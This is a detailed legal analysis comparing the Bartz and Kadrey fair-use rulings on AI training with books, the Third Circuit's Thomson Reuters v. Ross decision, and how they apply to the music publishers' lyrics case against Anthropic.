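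He also thought the public benefit of Meta's copying slightly favoured the company. Only benefits connected with new expression counted for much, so Llama's ability to help people write mattered more than its ability to help with their taxes. Because the plaintiffs had no real evidence of harm to weigh against this benefit, Meta won the fourth factor and the case on training.

Chhabria conceded that this conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". He indicated that he would have sent the fourth factor to trial if the authors had presented any evidence of dilution that a jury could have used to find for them, and that strong enough evidence might have won them summary judgment.

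### How far the ruling reaches

Chhabria predicted that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and therefore the fair use question overall. He found it hard to imagine that a company could fairly use copyrighted books to build a product worth billions while enabling an endless stream of competing works. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described the decision as a roadmap for future plaintiffs. But Chhabria did not need these predictions to rule for Meta, so another judge may treat them as dictum.

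He also said developers might win despite some dilution, for example if they trained for non-profit purposes such as medical research or national security, or if AI was unlikely to replace the suing authors' work.

The ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs. They had hoped to represent everyone whose work Meta had used, but Meta asked the court to decide fair use before considering a class action. This spared the company the expense of fighting over a class but left other copyright owners free to sue. Chhabria wrote that his decision established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had failed to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. He repeated the point nine months later in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), adding that market harm will often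 depend on the facts of each plaintiff's case.

Other copyright owners have since sued Meta, including the magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media, whose complaint also covers AI training. Chhabria took over three more suits by authors on 28 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

### The file-sharing claim

The thirteen authors still have a claim against Meta over how it downloaded their books. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, and by default the software also uploads the pieces they already have. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but it apparently didn't stop them during the download. The authors say Meta therefore distributed pirated books to others. Neither side had sought summary judgment on this claim in 2025, and Chhabria left it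 open because distribution is a separate right from reproduction.

In March 2026, Judge Chhabria reluctantly allowed the authors to add a claim of contributory infringement based on the same uploads, partly because he feared that their lawyers' mistake could harm other copyright owners who might later join a class. He criticised the lawyers for missing the claim in 2024. On the same day that he allowed it, the Supreme Court made contributory infringement harder to prove, and MLex expected that decision to test the new claim. Meta argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because sharing is inherent in BitTorrent.

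The two sides have spent much of the year gathering evidence on that defence. In September Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands its staff had typed on the servers used for the downloads, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. A month later he ordered the company to identify everyone who had decided to download LibGen or Anna's Archive, or to use BitTorrent to do so, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

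The authors also wanted the Ninth Circuit to immediately review whether downloading books from pirate libraries for training was fair use. Chhabria refused in July 2026. He called the issue "a difficult one" and acknowledged that Alsup had made "a good point", in an order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). But he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the Meta cases, and he wanted the appeals court to consider downloading and training together.

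The authors' opening brief on file sharing is due on 11 December 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. Chhabria will hear the motions on 25 February 2027 and has set the first trial, in Entrepreneur Media's case, for 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). The Ninth Circuit is therefore unlikely to review his fair use ruling before Judge Lee decides the lyrics motions, unless she takes until well into 2027.

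## Where do the two rulings conflict, and how much weight do they carry?

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both held that training on books was fair use, and they agreed on most steps of the analysis. They disagreed about whether competition from new AI-written works can count as harm, and about how to treat books that a developer took from pirate libraries. Neither ruling binds Judge Lee, and the Ninth Circuit has not reviewed them, so she can follow either judge or neither.

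| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of training | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
| Nature of the books | Favours authors, with little weight | Favours authors, with little weight |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use |
| Copied text in outputs | None reached users | Model could produce almost none |
| Lost training licence fees | Do not count | Do not count |
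| Competition from new AI works | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had no real evidence |
| Downloads from pirate libraries | A separate use, and not fair for the stored library | Part of the training, and fair |

### Where the judges agree

Both judges thought training was unusually transformative, but for different reasons. Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative", as the law firm Goodwin noted in *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), and accepted that a model learns from a book roughly as a pupil does. Chhabria rejected that comparison and focused on the finished tool, which could "exponentially multiply creative expression" because anybody can use it to write.

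Chhabria then counted the same ability to generate expression against developers under the fourth factor, because more expression also means more competition for existing authors. Alsup avoided this tension because he thought copyright exists to encourage new works, and so did not treat them as a harm.

### Chhabria's criticism of Alsup

In the introduction to his opinion, Chhabria criticised his colleague Alsup by name for having "focused heavily on the transformative nature of generative AI" while brushing aside the harm it can do to the market for the works it trains on. He called Alsup's comparison of training to teaching children to write "inapt", because teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. He said the comparison was no basis for "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis".

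The two judges disagree here on a question of law. Alsup thought copyright protects authors from copying but not from competition. Chhabria reasoned from copyright's aim of preserving the incentive "for human beings to create", which competing works can weaken even if they copy nothing.

Alsup's position is intuitively appealing. Suppose a publisher hired ten thousand people to read romance novels and then write a million of their own. Existing novelists might lose most of their income, but they would have no copyright claim, because nobody had copied their books. The best reply for Chhabria is that an AI developer does make copies and needs fair use to excuse them, so a court has to consider what the copying leads to. He also told plaintiffs to isolate the harm that training on copyrighted works adds, which matters because copyright owners could otherwise use the copying as a pretext for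 blocking competition it did not cause.

Chhabria also partly answered the question of how many competing works are too many. Market harm is already a question of degree under *Campbell*, which requires courts to ask whether widespread copying of the same sort would have a "substantially adverse impact" on the market. He accepted that the law might tolerate "a little bit of competition" when a use is transformative. Judges would still have to decide how much harm is substantial, as they do in other fair use cases.

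### Pirated books

Chhabria's other disagreement with Alsup was over whether to judge a download separately from the training it served. He noted it less prominently, by putting "contra" before a citation to Alsup's order.

Some of this difference comes from the facts. Anthropic kept books after deciding never to train on them again, whereas Chhabria found that every download the authors had identified ultimately served training. The authors objected that Meta had used its first LibGen download only to see whether books made good training data, but Chhabria thought that was a reasonable first step. They also said that Meta had never trained on some of its later copies, but they had no evidence of this. Chhabria added that fair use does not require a copier to make as few copies as possible.

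The judges also disagree in principle about whether training can excuse piracy. Alsup counted each pirated download as a lost sale and doubted that training could ever excuse one. Chhabria wrote that the loss of "isolated sales to AI developers" could not outweigh such a transformative purpose. He thought it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries. He admitted that this example does not closely match Meta's case, because Meta was better able to get its books elsewhere.

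Chhabria was less sure whether a copier's bad faith matters. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit said that anyone claiming fair use must act in good faith, but in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role. Chhabria concluded that bad faith would not have changed the result for Meta.

This second conflict has little bearing on the 499 lyrics, because the publishers do not say those lyrics came from pirate libraries. It matters much more for their separate BitTorrent suit.

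### One example under both tests

Suppose a developer copies the lyrics of 100 songs from public websites and trains a model on them, along with much other text. The model never reproduces any of those lyrics. Its users generate a million new lyrics, none similar enough to an existing song to infringe. The owners of the 100 songs sue over the copies made in training.

Alsup would probably find fair use, because the developer used the copies to build a system that writes new text and no infringing text reached the public. The million new lyrics would make no difference, because they don't copy anyone's work. The owners could still lose even if they proved that AI lyrics had cost them half their income. To win, they would need different facts, such as outputs that reproduced their songs, or copies that the developer had kept for some other purpose.

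Chhabria would ask whether the developer had built a general-purpose model or one designed to write competing lyrics. He would probably consider the training at least somewhat transformative either way, but if it was less transformative, the owners might not have to prove harm as decisively. He would then look for evidence that this model, and not some other, wrote the lyrics competing with the 100 songs. Because lyrics that nobody reads or sings would not harm the owners, however many there are, he would also look at who uses them and whether those people would otherwise have paid for the originals.

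He would also compare the owners' income with what they would have earned if developers could not train on copyrighted works. Suppose the songs earned $1 million a year before the model appeared and $800,000 after. If a model trained only on public domain text would have reduced their earnings to $850,000 anyway, the copying accounts for $50,000 of the $200,000 loss. The owners would have to persuade him that this $50,000, or the larger loss they could expect in future, outweighed the transformative purpose. If the developer had a credible study showing no loss and the owners had only predictions, the developer would win. If both sides had solid evidence, a jury would decide the factual dispute.

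Chhabria left unclear which works this comparison should remove from the training data. In one passage he imagined a world in which models "weren't trained on copyrighted books" at all. In another, he asked what would happen if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' own books. The choice could decide the lyrics case because only 100 songs are at issue. Removing them from a training set of billions of words would hardly change what the model can write, so under the narrower comparison the owners could prove almost no harm. Removing all copyrighted lyrics might change it a great deal. The broader comparison fits *Campbell* better, because courts applying the fourth factor consider what would happen if everybody copied in the same way.

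The choice between the two tests also affects whether Judge Lee needs a trial, because a factual dispute prevents summary judgment only if it could change the result. Under Alsup's test, a disagreement between experts about how much AI lyrics hurt the publishers could not change the result, so Lee could rule on the point without a trial. A jury might have to resolve the same disagreement under Chhabria's test.

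### What binds Judge Lee

A federal trial judge in California must follow the Supreme Court and the published decisions of the Ninth Circuit, but not the decisions of other trial judges, even those on the same court. The Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a trial judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. Chhabria was therefore free to reject Alsup's reasoning two days after Alsup published it, and Lee is free to reject both judges' reasoning.

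Decisions that do not bind a judge can still persuade her. Both book rulings relied heavily on decisions of the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, which do not bind courts in California. The law firm Kilpatrick points out that Alsup drew in part on *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), in which the Second Circuit approved scanning millions of books to make them searchable and to give accessible copies to people with print disabilities. Lee may find *Bartz* or *Kadrey* equally useful, particularly where the two agree.

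Both judges declined to count lost licence fees, and *Tresóna*, the Ninth Circuit decision that Chhabria relied on, is binding authority for that conclusion. Lee must exclude such fees if she finds that training on lyrics was transformative. If she does not, *Tresóna* no longer requires her to exclude them, and neither book ruling helps Anthropic much on the point.

No such authority supports market dilution. Chhabria and Alsup read the same Supreme Court and Ninth Circuit decisions, chiefly *Campbell* and *Sega*, and drew opposite conclusions, so Lee has to interpret those decisions herself.

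### Holding and dictum

A court's holding is the part of its reasoning that it needed to reach the result, and the rest is dictum. The distinction matters most for appeals courts, because lower courts must follow their holdings. But the Ninth Circuit said in *Barapind v. Enomoto* (2005) that a point its judges resolve after reasoned consideration can bind later courts even if it wasn't strictly necessary to the result. Trial court rulings bind nobody in other cases, so for them the distinction is only a guide to how much weight a statement deserves. A judge has less reason to test a view that doesn't affect the result, and the side that dislikes it may have nothing to appeal.

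Most of what Chhabria wrote about dilution is dictum by this standard. Meta would still have won if he had accepted its argument that dilution never counts, so he did not need to decide that it does. His prediction that most training on copyrighted works will be illegal was even less necessary to the result, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) described it as dicta on the day of the ruling. His finding that lost licence fees do not count mattered to the result, because Meta could not have won so easily if they did. His finding that plaintiffs cannot answer a defendant's evidence with speculation also mattered to the result.

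The publishers can fairly reply that Chhabria's account of dilution was more than an aside, because he explained what a plaintiff must prove and found the authors' evidence inadequate. That holds even if a different test would have produced the same result.

Alsup's view that competition from new works is irrelevant has a better claim to be a holding than Chhabria's opposing view. Alsup had assumed in the authors' favour that a flood of competing works would come, so he had to decide whether it mattered before he could count the fourth factor for Anthropic. But Chhabria gave the question far more thought and answered the main objections to his view. A judge who is bound by neither ruling may well care more about the arguments than about which view is a holding.

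### Why the Ninth Circuit has not settled the conflict

The *Bartz* settlement ended any realistic chance of an appeal on fair use in that case. Other judges can still consider the order, and Anthropic cited it to Judge Lee months after agreeing to settle.

*Kadrey* could still reach the Ninth Circuit. Parties in federal court usually can't appeal until there is a final judgment, and the authors' claim over file sharing is unresolved. A judge may allow an earlier appeal on an important legal question if there are substantial grounds for disagreement and a quick answer would help to end the case. The appeals court must also agree to hear it. Chhabria refused to allow the authors an early appeal in July 2026.

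Even a full appeal in *Kadrey* might not settle whether dilution counts. The Ninth Circuit would decide the legal questions without deferring to Chhabria, but it would have the same thin evidence. It could uphold the judgment on the ground that the authors had not proved any harm, and leave the dilution question for a case with a better record. The lyrics case might be that case if either side appeals Judge Lee's eventual decision.

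### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It upheld the Delaware judgment against Ross Intelligence, the legal research start-up whose case Alsup had distinguished in *Bartz*.

Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database of court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion, and link them to the relevant passages. A contractor for Ross used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question, often based on a headnote, and four to six passages from court opinions. The contractor labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, and the great ones were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. From these examples, Ross's program learned which passages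 best answer a legal question. It then searched about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, and showed users the passages it found.

In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as the trial judge, held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. According to the law firm Klehr Harrison, he found that the second and third factors favoured Ross but gave more weight to the first and fourth, which favoured Thomson Reuters. He had earlier left market harm to a jury, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that he became convinced that Ross threatened both Westlaw and a possible market for AI training data.

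That last point conflicts less than it seems to with the two book rulings. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees because they found the training transformative, whereas Bibas had found that Ross's use was not. All three judges could accept the same rule about fees and still reach these results.

Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reports that Ross described its use on appeal as "spectacularly transformative". The appeals court was not persuaded, and Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose" to compete directly with their owner. Ross had run advertisements comparing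 itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. That distinction helps Anthropic, since Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative largely because the finished models could write new text. A court can therefore accept the ruling against Ross and still find training Claude transformative.

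Copyright owners can use the same facts, though, because Ross lost even though its users saw only court opinions and never the headnotes. In *Bartz*, Alsup relied repeatedly on the absence of infringing output. After *Ross*, a developer cannot assume that this absence is enough for fair use when its product competes with the source of its training data. However, the competition in *Ross* was unusually direct, with customers dropping one legal research service for another, while Chhabria's theory concerns less direct competition.

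Before the appeal hearing in the Ross case, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed the main differences between that case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system was not generative, it competed more directly with the copyright owner, and the legal summaries it used involved relatively little creativity. The first two differences make it easier for Anthropic to distinguish the case. The third favours the music publishers, since song lyrics get stronger copyright protection than such summaries do.

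Interest groups disagree about how far the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sums up the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and supported the authors in *Kadrey*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for its treatment of fair use and for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

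Some accounts overstate the Ross ruling. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves summarised the holding more narrowly, citing Ross's similar purpose and its aim to compete directly. The broad rule Mills describes would also conflict with *Tresóna* whenever the training was transformative, and *Tresóna* would prevail in California.

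The Third Circuit's decision does not bind Judge Lee. It came at the end of the briefing in the lyrics case, three weeks before the hearing. Her court's local rules allow a party to file a new decision after its last brief, but without further argument, so neither side had much room to explain in writing what *Ross* means for lyrics. The Supreme Court could issue a ruling that binds all courts. Ross ordinarily has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Court to take the case, or longer if it first asks the Third Circuit for a rehearing.

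### How litigants use the book rulings

Anthropic cites both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* in the lyrics case. The developer won on training in both, but the two judges excused the training for partly incompatible reasons. Anthropic can rely on both rulings to argue that training is transformative. On dilution, it needs the court to accept Alsup's view, or it needs the publishers' evidence to fail as the plaintiffs' evidence did in *Kadrey*.

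The music publishers, by contrast, want the court to adopt Chhabria's view of market harm but reach a different result, so they stress facts that were missing from both book cases, especially that Claude gave lyrics to users. Their argument about synthetic lyrics also uses the theory of market harm that Chhabria outlined for future plaintiffs, which the US Copyright Office had endorsed a few weeks before he ruled.

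Meta is trying to extend its victory to the file-sharing claim. Its defence relies on Chhabria's view that courts should judge each step by its ultimate purpose, though he treats distribution as a separate right. Meta's argument would be even harder to make under Alsup's approach, which judges each use separately. In July 2026, Chhabria took a more sympathetic view of Alsup's reasoning, which suggests that the two judges may now be closer on pirated downloads than when they ruled.

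## Is training on lyrics transformative in the way training on books was?

Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is transformative in the same way because it used both lyrics and books to teach a general-purpose model how language works. The publishers reply that *Warhol* requires Judge Lee to look at lyrics in particular, and that Anthropic copied them so that Claude could supply lyrics and write new ones. Anthropic has the stronger argument when training is considered by itself. But the publishers say they have evidence about the training's purpose that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked, and that evidence could make the training less transformative than it was in those cases.

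### One process for all text

In its motion, Anthropic treats training as a single use of a vast body of text, with no separate purpose for the lyrics. It says it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, according to MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026). PYMNTS quotes the company as saying that the material served to "help Claude understand human language".

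Konnath (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*, reports that Anthropic also compares Claude's learning to the way people read works and absorb their themes. Alsup accepted much the same analogy, but Chhabria rejected it. Anthropic doesn't need the analogy, because Chhabria still found training highly transformative by comparing what readers do with a book to what people do with a finished model. The same method works for lyrics, since people sing songs, listen to them and look up the words, and most of what Claude does, such as writing code, is nothing like that.

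CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that filed its amicus brief with two similar groups, argues that a developer who only wanted to supply lyrics on demand would build a database, which needs far less computing power than a language model. This is a good reason to think supplying lyrics was not Claude's main purpose. It could still have been part of the purpose, because a company that wants an assistant to answer every kind of question may well want it to answer questions about songs.

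*Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2026), by Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet, two law professors who support Anthropic, argues that the training in this case is the same training that Alsup approved, and that he approved it even on the assumption that Claude had memorised the books. That second point bears on the Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026), which relies heavily on memorisation. It cites a study by Stanford and Yale researchers who extracted books from commercial models, and argues that making and storing copies of texts is not at all transformative. To accept that, Judge Lee would have to disagree with Alsup, who thought stored text did not matter as long as none of it reached users.

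Ninth Circuit precedent also helps Anthropic. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the court allowed search engines to copy photographs and show them as thumbnails, because the thumbnails helped people find things online. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), it allowed a company to copy PlayStation software to develop a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer. The RIAA, the record companies' trade body, objects to such comparisons in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), arguing that the copier in *Sega* studied computer code to learn how it functioned, whereas lyrics are highly expressive. That distinguishes the software cases but not the thumbnail cases, since photographs are expressive too. A better distinction is that a thumbnail leads people to the original picture, while a new lyric written by Claude doesn't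 lead people to an old one.

### Which use counts under Warhol?

The publishers rely on a passage in *Warhol* where the Supreme Court told courts to analyse the specific use the plaintiff challenges, because the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say Anthropic trained Claude on their lyrics so that it could repeat them, rework them and write new ones. They argue that repeating a lyric has no further purpose, because people get from Claude what they would otherwise get from a licensed site. For reworked lyrics, they cite the Court's remark that a commercial remix is not transformative just because it adds new expression, since otherwise the copyright owner's right to make derivative works would mean little.

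The publishers argue that new lyrics serve the same purpose as old ones. An advertiser who needs words for a jingle can ask Claude for them instead of paying a songwriter whose work helped train it. The publishers compare this to Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. But Ross's program only did legal research, while Claude has many uses that do not compete with songwriters.

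The publishers consider those other uses irrelevant and say Anthropic has no evidence that training on lyrics helped Claude write code, solve equations or interpret radiology images. In August they added that Anthropic could not argue "with a straight face" that it had copied "American Pie" to prepare Claude for drug research or removing lead cables from Lake Tahoe (quoted in MLex, *Music publishers say Claude AI does not ‘transform’ copied lyrics*, 2026).

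CCIA uses the same kind of example to argue the opposite. It mentions that Claude helped NASA engineers plan a 400-metre drive for a Mars rover, and says that such tasks have no connection with the expressive purpose of anything in the training data. CCIA takes this to show that the training is transformative, while the publishers take it to show that their lyrics had nothing to do with the task.

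Both sides claim to follow *Warhol*, but they divide the copying differently. The publishers separate lyrics from other text, and treat training and output as parts of one use. Lee and Tushnet keep all the training text together and treat any infringing output as a separate use. Alsup's method in *Bartz* was closer to Lee and Tushnet's, since he separated training from storage but did not separate one kind of book from another. *Warhol* does not settle which division is right, because it involved one photograph and one licence, and the Court did not have to decide how to describe a process that copies billions of works at once.

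The publishers complain that Alsup and Chhabria both considered the use of text in general. They have to call this a mistake, because their argument would also have worked against Anthropic and Meta in the book cases, where nobody showed that Andrea Bartz's novels had taught Claude to write code or that Sarah Silverman's memoir had taught Llama to edit emails. To accept the argument, Judge Lee would have to reject part of both judges' reasoning, not just point to differences between books and lyrics.

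The argument also works against the publishers. Leaving 499 songs out of a training set of billions of words probably would not make Claude worse at coding, or noticeably worse at writing new lyrics. If the songs contributed too little to Claude's useful abilities to count, it is hard to see how they contributed enough to its ability to compete with songwriters. The publishers could answer that lyrics as a whole help Claude write songs more than they help it write code. That is plausible, but they would have to give up the focus on specific works that they say *Warhol* requires.

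Their argument about repetition is stronger, because a model's ability to recite a particular song from memory depends on training on that song's words.

### The company's records

Anthropic says it did not intend Claude to output the lyrics. The publishers answer that Anthropic's records from the time show it trained on the lyrics "precisely so the model could respond to queries for those lyrics". If they are right, this is an important difference from the book cases. Chhabria accepted that training could be less transformative when a developer designs a model to compete with its training data, so the publishers can make this argument without asking Judge Lee to reject his reasoning.

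*Warhol*, however, limits how much the publishers can rely on the records. The Court treated the purpose of a use as an objective question about what the copier did with the work, which the copier's intent alone cannot settle. The publishers cite this rule against Anthropic's claim that it only wanted to teach Claude language, but the rule would apply equally to a message in which an employee hoped that Claude would know a lot of songs.

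Records of what Anthropic did would count for more. If they showed that engineers had given lyric websites extra weight in training, or had rewarded Claude for reciting songs correctly, then Anthropic would have used lyrics differently from other web text. It could no longer describe the training as a single process applied to all text alike.

If the records support more than one account of what Anthropic did, Judge Lee may have to leave that question for trial. She could also conclude the company had a mixed purpose. Chhabria treated transformation as a matter of degree, so Lee could find the training transformative, but less so than the training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The publishers would then need less evidence of market harm to win.

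### Commercial purpose and the reach of Warhol

The publishers also argue that both judges paid too little attention to commercial purpose. Under *Warhol*, a court must weigh how far a use's purpose differs from the original's against the use's commercial nature. The publishers say that Alsup did not consider commercial purpose when he assessed the training copies under the first factor, and that Chhabria acknowledged it but gave it no weight. Their complaint about Chhabria is overstated, because he counted Meta's commercial purpose against the company but thought the transformation mattered more.

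Anthropic's use is also plainly commercial. The publishers, who put the company's value at $380 billion, argue that a rich copier's failure to pay does more damage to the incentive to create. But the statutory question is whether the use is commercial, not how rich the user is. Commercial use also doesn't make two different purposes similar. It weighs most heavily when the original and the copy share a purpose, so this argument depends on the earlier one about lyrics. CCIA notes that the Supreme Court found Google's copying of Oracle's code fair even though it was commercial.

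The publishers call *Warhol* a "sea change" and want Judge Lee to be wary of older decisions that took a broader view of transformation. The digital rights group EFF disagrees. Its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) points out that the Court reaffirmed *Campbell* and *Google v. Oracle*. Each side is partly right. *Warhol* weakened decisions that had found a use transformative because it gave the original a new meaning or look. It had much less effect on the search engine and software cases, which Anthropic needs, because those were already decided based on the purpose of the use. Alsup and Chhabria also both applied *Warhol* when they ruled two years later.

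Before they reach the four factors, the publishers argue that fair use exists to encourage human creativity and that Claude, as a machine, does not respond to incentives. They cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. EFF replies that people use Claude to express their own ideas, much as photographers use cameras. It also cites the thumbnail cases, which are harder for the publishers to answer because the Ninth Circuit found that a search engine's display of thumbnails was fair use even though it created no new work of authorship.

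### Does Anthropic need lyrics?

Anthropic says it has no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers reply that it therefore has no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). In *Warhol*, the Court explained that copying may be justified if it is reasonably necessary for the copier's new purpose. A parody has to borrow from the song it mocks, or listeners will not recognise the target. A songwriter who borrows the tune to mock something else has a weaker justification. The publishers see Anthropic as more like that songwriter, because other text would have served just as well.

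This puts Anthropic in a difficult position. If lyrics are useful for training because of how songwriters write, Anthropic copied them for their creative expression and could have offered to pay. If they are not useful, it could have left them out.

Lee and Tushnet offer the fullest reply, arguing that Anthropic needed scale. They recount researchers' discovery that language models improve predictably with more text, more computing power and larger model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind tested 400 models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and concluded that developers had been using too little text and should increase it roughly in proportion to model size. Lee and Tushnet argue that nobody could license so much material from the web.

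That explains why Anthropic needed a lot of text, but not why it needed song lyrics. If a typical lyric has 300 words, the 499 works in the suit contain about 150,000 words in total, roughly the length of a long novel. They would make up 0.015% of a training set of just one billion words, so leaving them out would hardly have reduced the amount of text Anthropic had.

But almost every copyright owner could say the same. No single work matters much in a collection of that size, and if each owner could have its work removed for that reason, very little would be left to train on. The publishers complain that neither judge, in deciding whether training was transformative, asked whether the developer needed the particular works in the case. Alsup did consider that question, but under the third factor, and he did not require Anthropic to justify each book separately.

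The publishers would do better to argue about lyrics as a category. The record in *Kadrey* included evidence that books are especially good training material. The Association of American Publishers says something similar about edited books, scholarly journals and news. Anthropic makes no such claim for lyrics, and says only that it collected them with everything else. It could probably have excluded the main lyric websites without losing much, although lyrics quoted in reviews and forums would have remained in the training data.

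How much Anthropic's need for lyrics matters depends on what Judge Lee decides about the purpose of the copying. Under *Warhol*, a separate justification is particularly relevant when the copy has much the same purpose as the original or might replace it in the market. If she finds that Anthropic used lyrics to teach Claude language in general, that different purpose does much to justify the copying, and lyrics were a reasonable part of a broad sample of text. If she finds that Anthropic used them so that Claude could supply or write lyrics, then it did need them, but for a purpose it shares with the publishers. A lack of need does not defeat fair use by itself on either view.

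### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the publishers. In *Leadsinger*, which binds Judge Lee, the Ninth Circuit placed lyrics at the core of copyright protection and rejected a karaoke company's claim that showing them on a screen was fair use. But Alsup and Chhabria also counted this factor against the developers and gave it little weight, and nothing about lyrics obviously requires Lee to give it much more. *Leadsinger* may matter more for Claude's outputs, because the karaoke company also gave people lyrics to read.

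Both book rulings accepted the copying of whole works under the third fair use factor, the amount used, but some of the judges' reasons apply less well to songs. Books were valuable to Meta partly because they help a model learn to handle long passages, and few lyrics are long enough to do that. Both judges also relied on the fact that users could not get the books back out. That reason helps Anthropic only if Claude did not output the lyrics to users, and the publishers say it did.

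## What changes when Claude reproduces the lyrics?

Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* involved a model that gave users any meaningful amount of the plaintiffs' books. The music publishers say Claude has reproduced the lyrics to all 499 songs, which is the most obvious factual difference from the book cases. The alleged copying gives the publishers a claim over Claude's outputs that could succeed even if the training was fair use. It also weakens Anthropic's defence of the training, more clearly under Chhabria's reasoning than under Alsup's.

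In Concord Music Group's motion, the publishers quote both judges as recognizing market harm. They cite Alsup's remark that infringing copies in the hands of the public would make "a different case", and Chhabria's that it would be "easier to conclude" that a model harms the market for books if it can regurgitate them or generate substantially similar text. The publishers' description is accurate for Chhabria. Alsup was also discussing market harm, but he said only that the case would be different, not that the authors would win.

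### Four kinds of output

The parties disagree about at least four kinds of text. The first is a lyric that Claude supplies when a user asks for the words of a particular song. The second is an existing lyric that Claude includes in its response to some other prompt. In their 2023 complaint, the publishers said they had asked Claude for a song about the death of Buddy Holly and received lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". Knowing Machines' *Concord v. Anthropic* also describes cases in which the publishers named no song and still got significant portions of existing lyrics.

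In the third kind, mash-ups and altered versions, Claude mixes lines from a song with other lyrics or new text, or returns the song with some words changed. The fourth kind, synthetic lyrics, does not copy any one song.

| Kind of output | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics on direct request | No comparable output reached users | Llama could reproduce almost none of the books |
| Lyrics in answer to other prompts | No comparable output reached users | Llama could reproduce almost none of the books |
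| Mash-ups and altered versions | The authors made no claim about derivative works | The authors called Llama's imitations "repackaging", but had no evidence of it |
| Synthetic lyrics | Competition from new works does not count | Such competition counts, but the authors had no real evidence |

The two judges decided a comparable question only for the last kind, and they disagreed. *Bartz* is even less useful on mash-ups than the table suggests. According to a footnote in the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the authors based their claims only on the right to reproduce their books, not on the separate right to prepare derivative works. The music publishers rely on both rights.

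The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. A "new" song containing two lines of "American Pie" could belong to the second kind or the third, and the publishers' motion groups mash-ups with lyrics that appear unasked. Judge Lee has complained that she cannot get clear answers about the kinds, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She needs those answers because the legal arguments apply differently to each kind.

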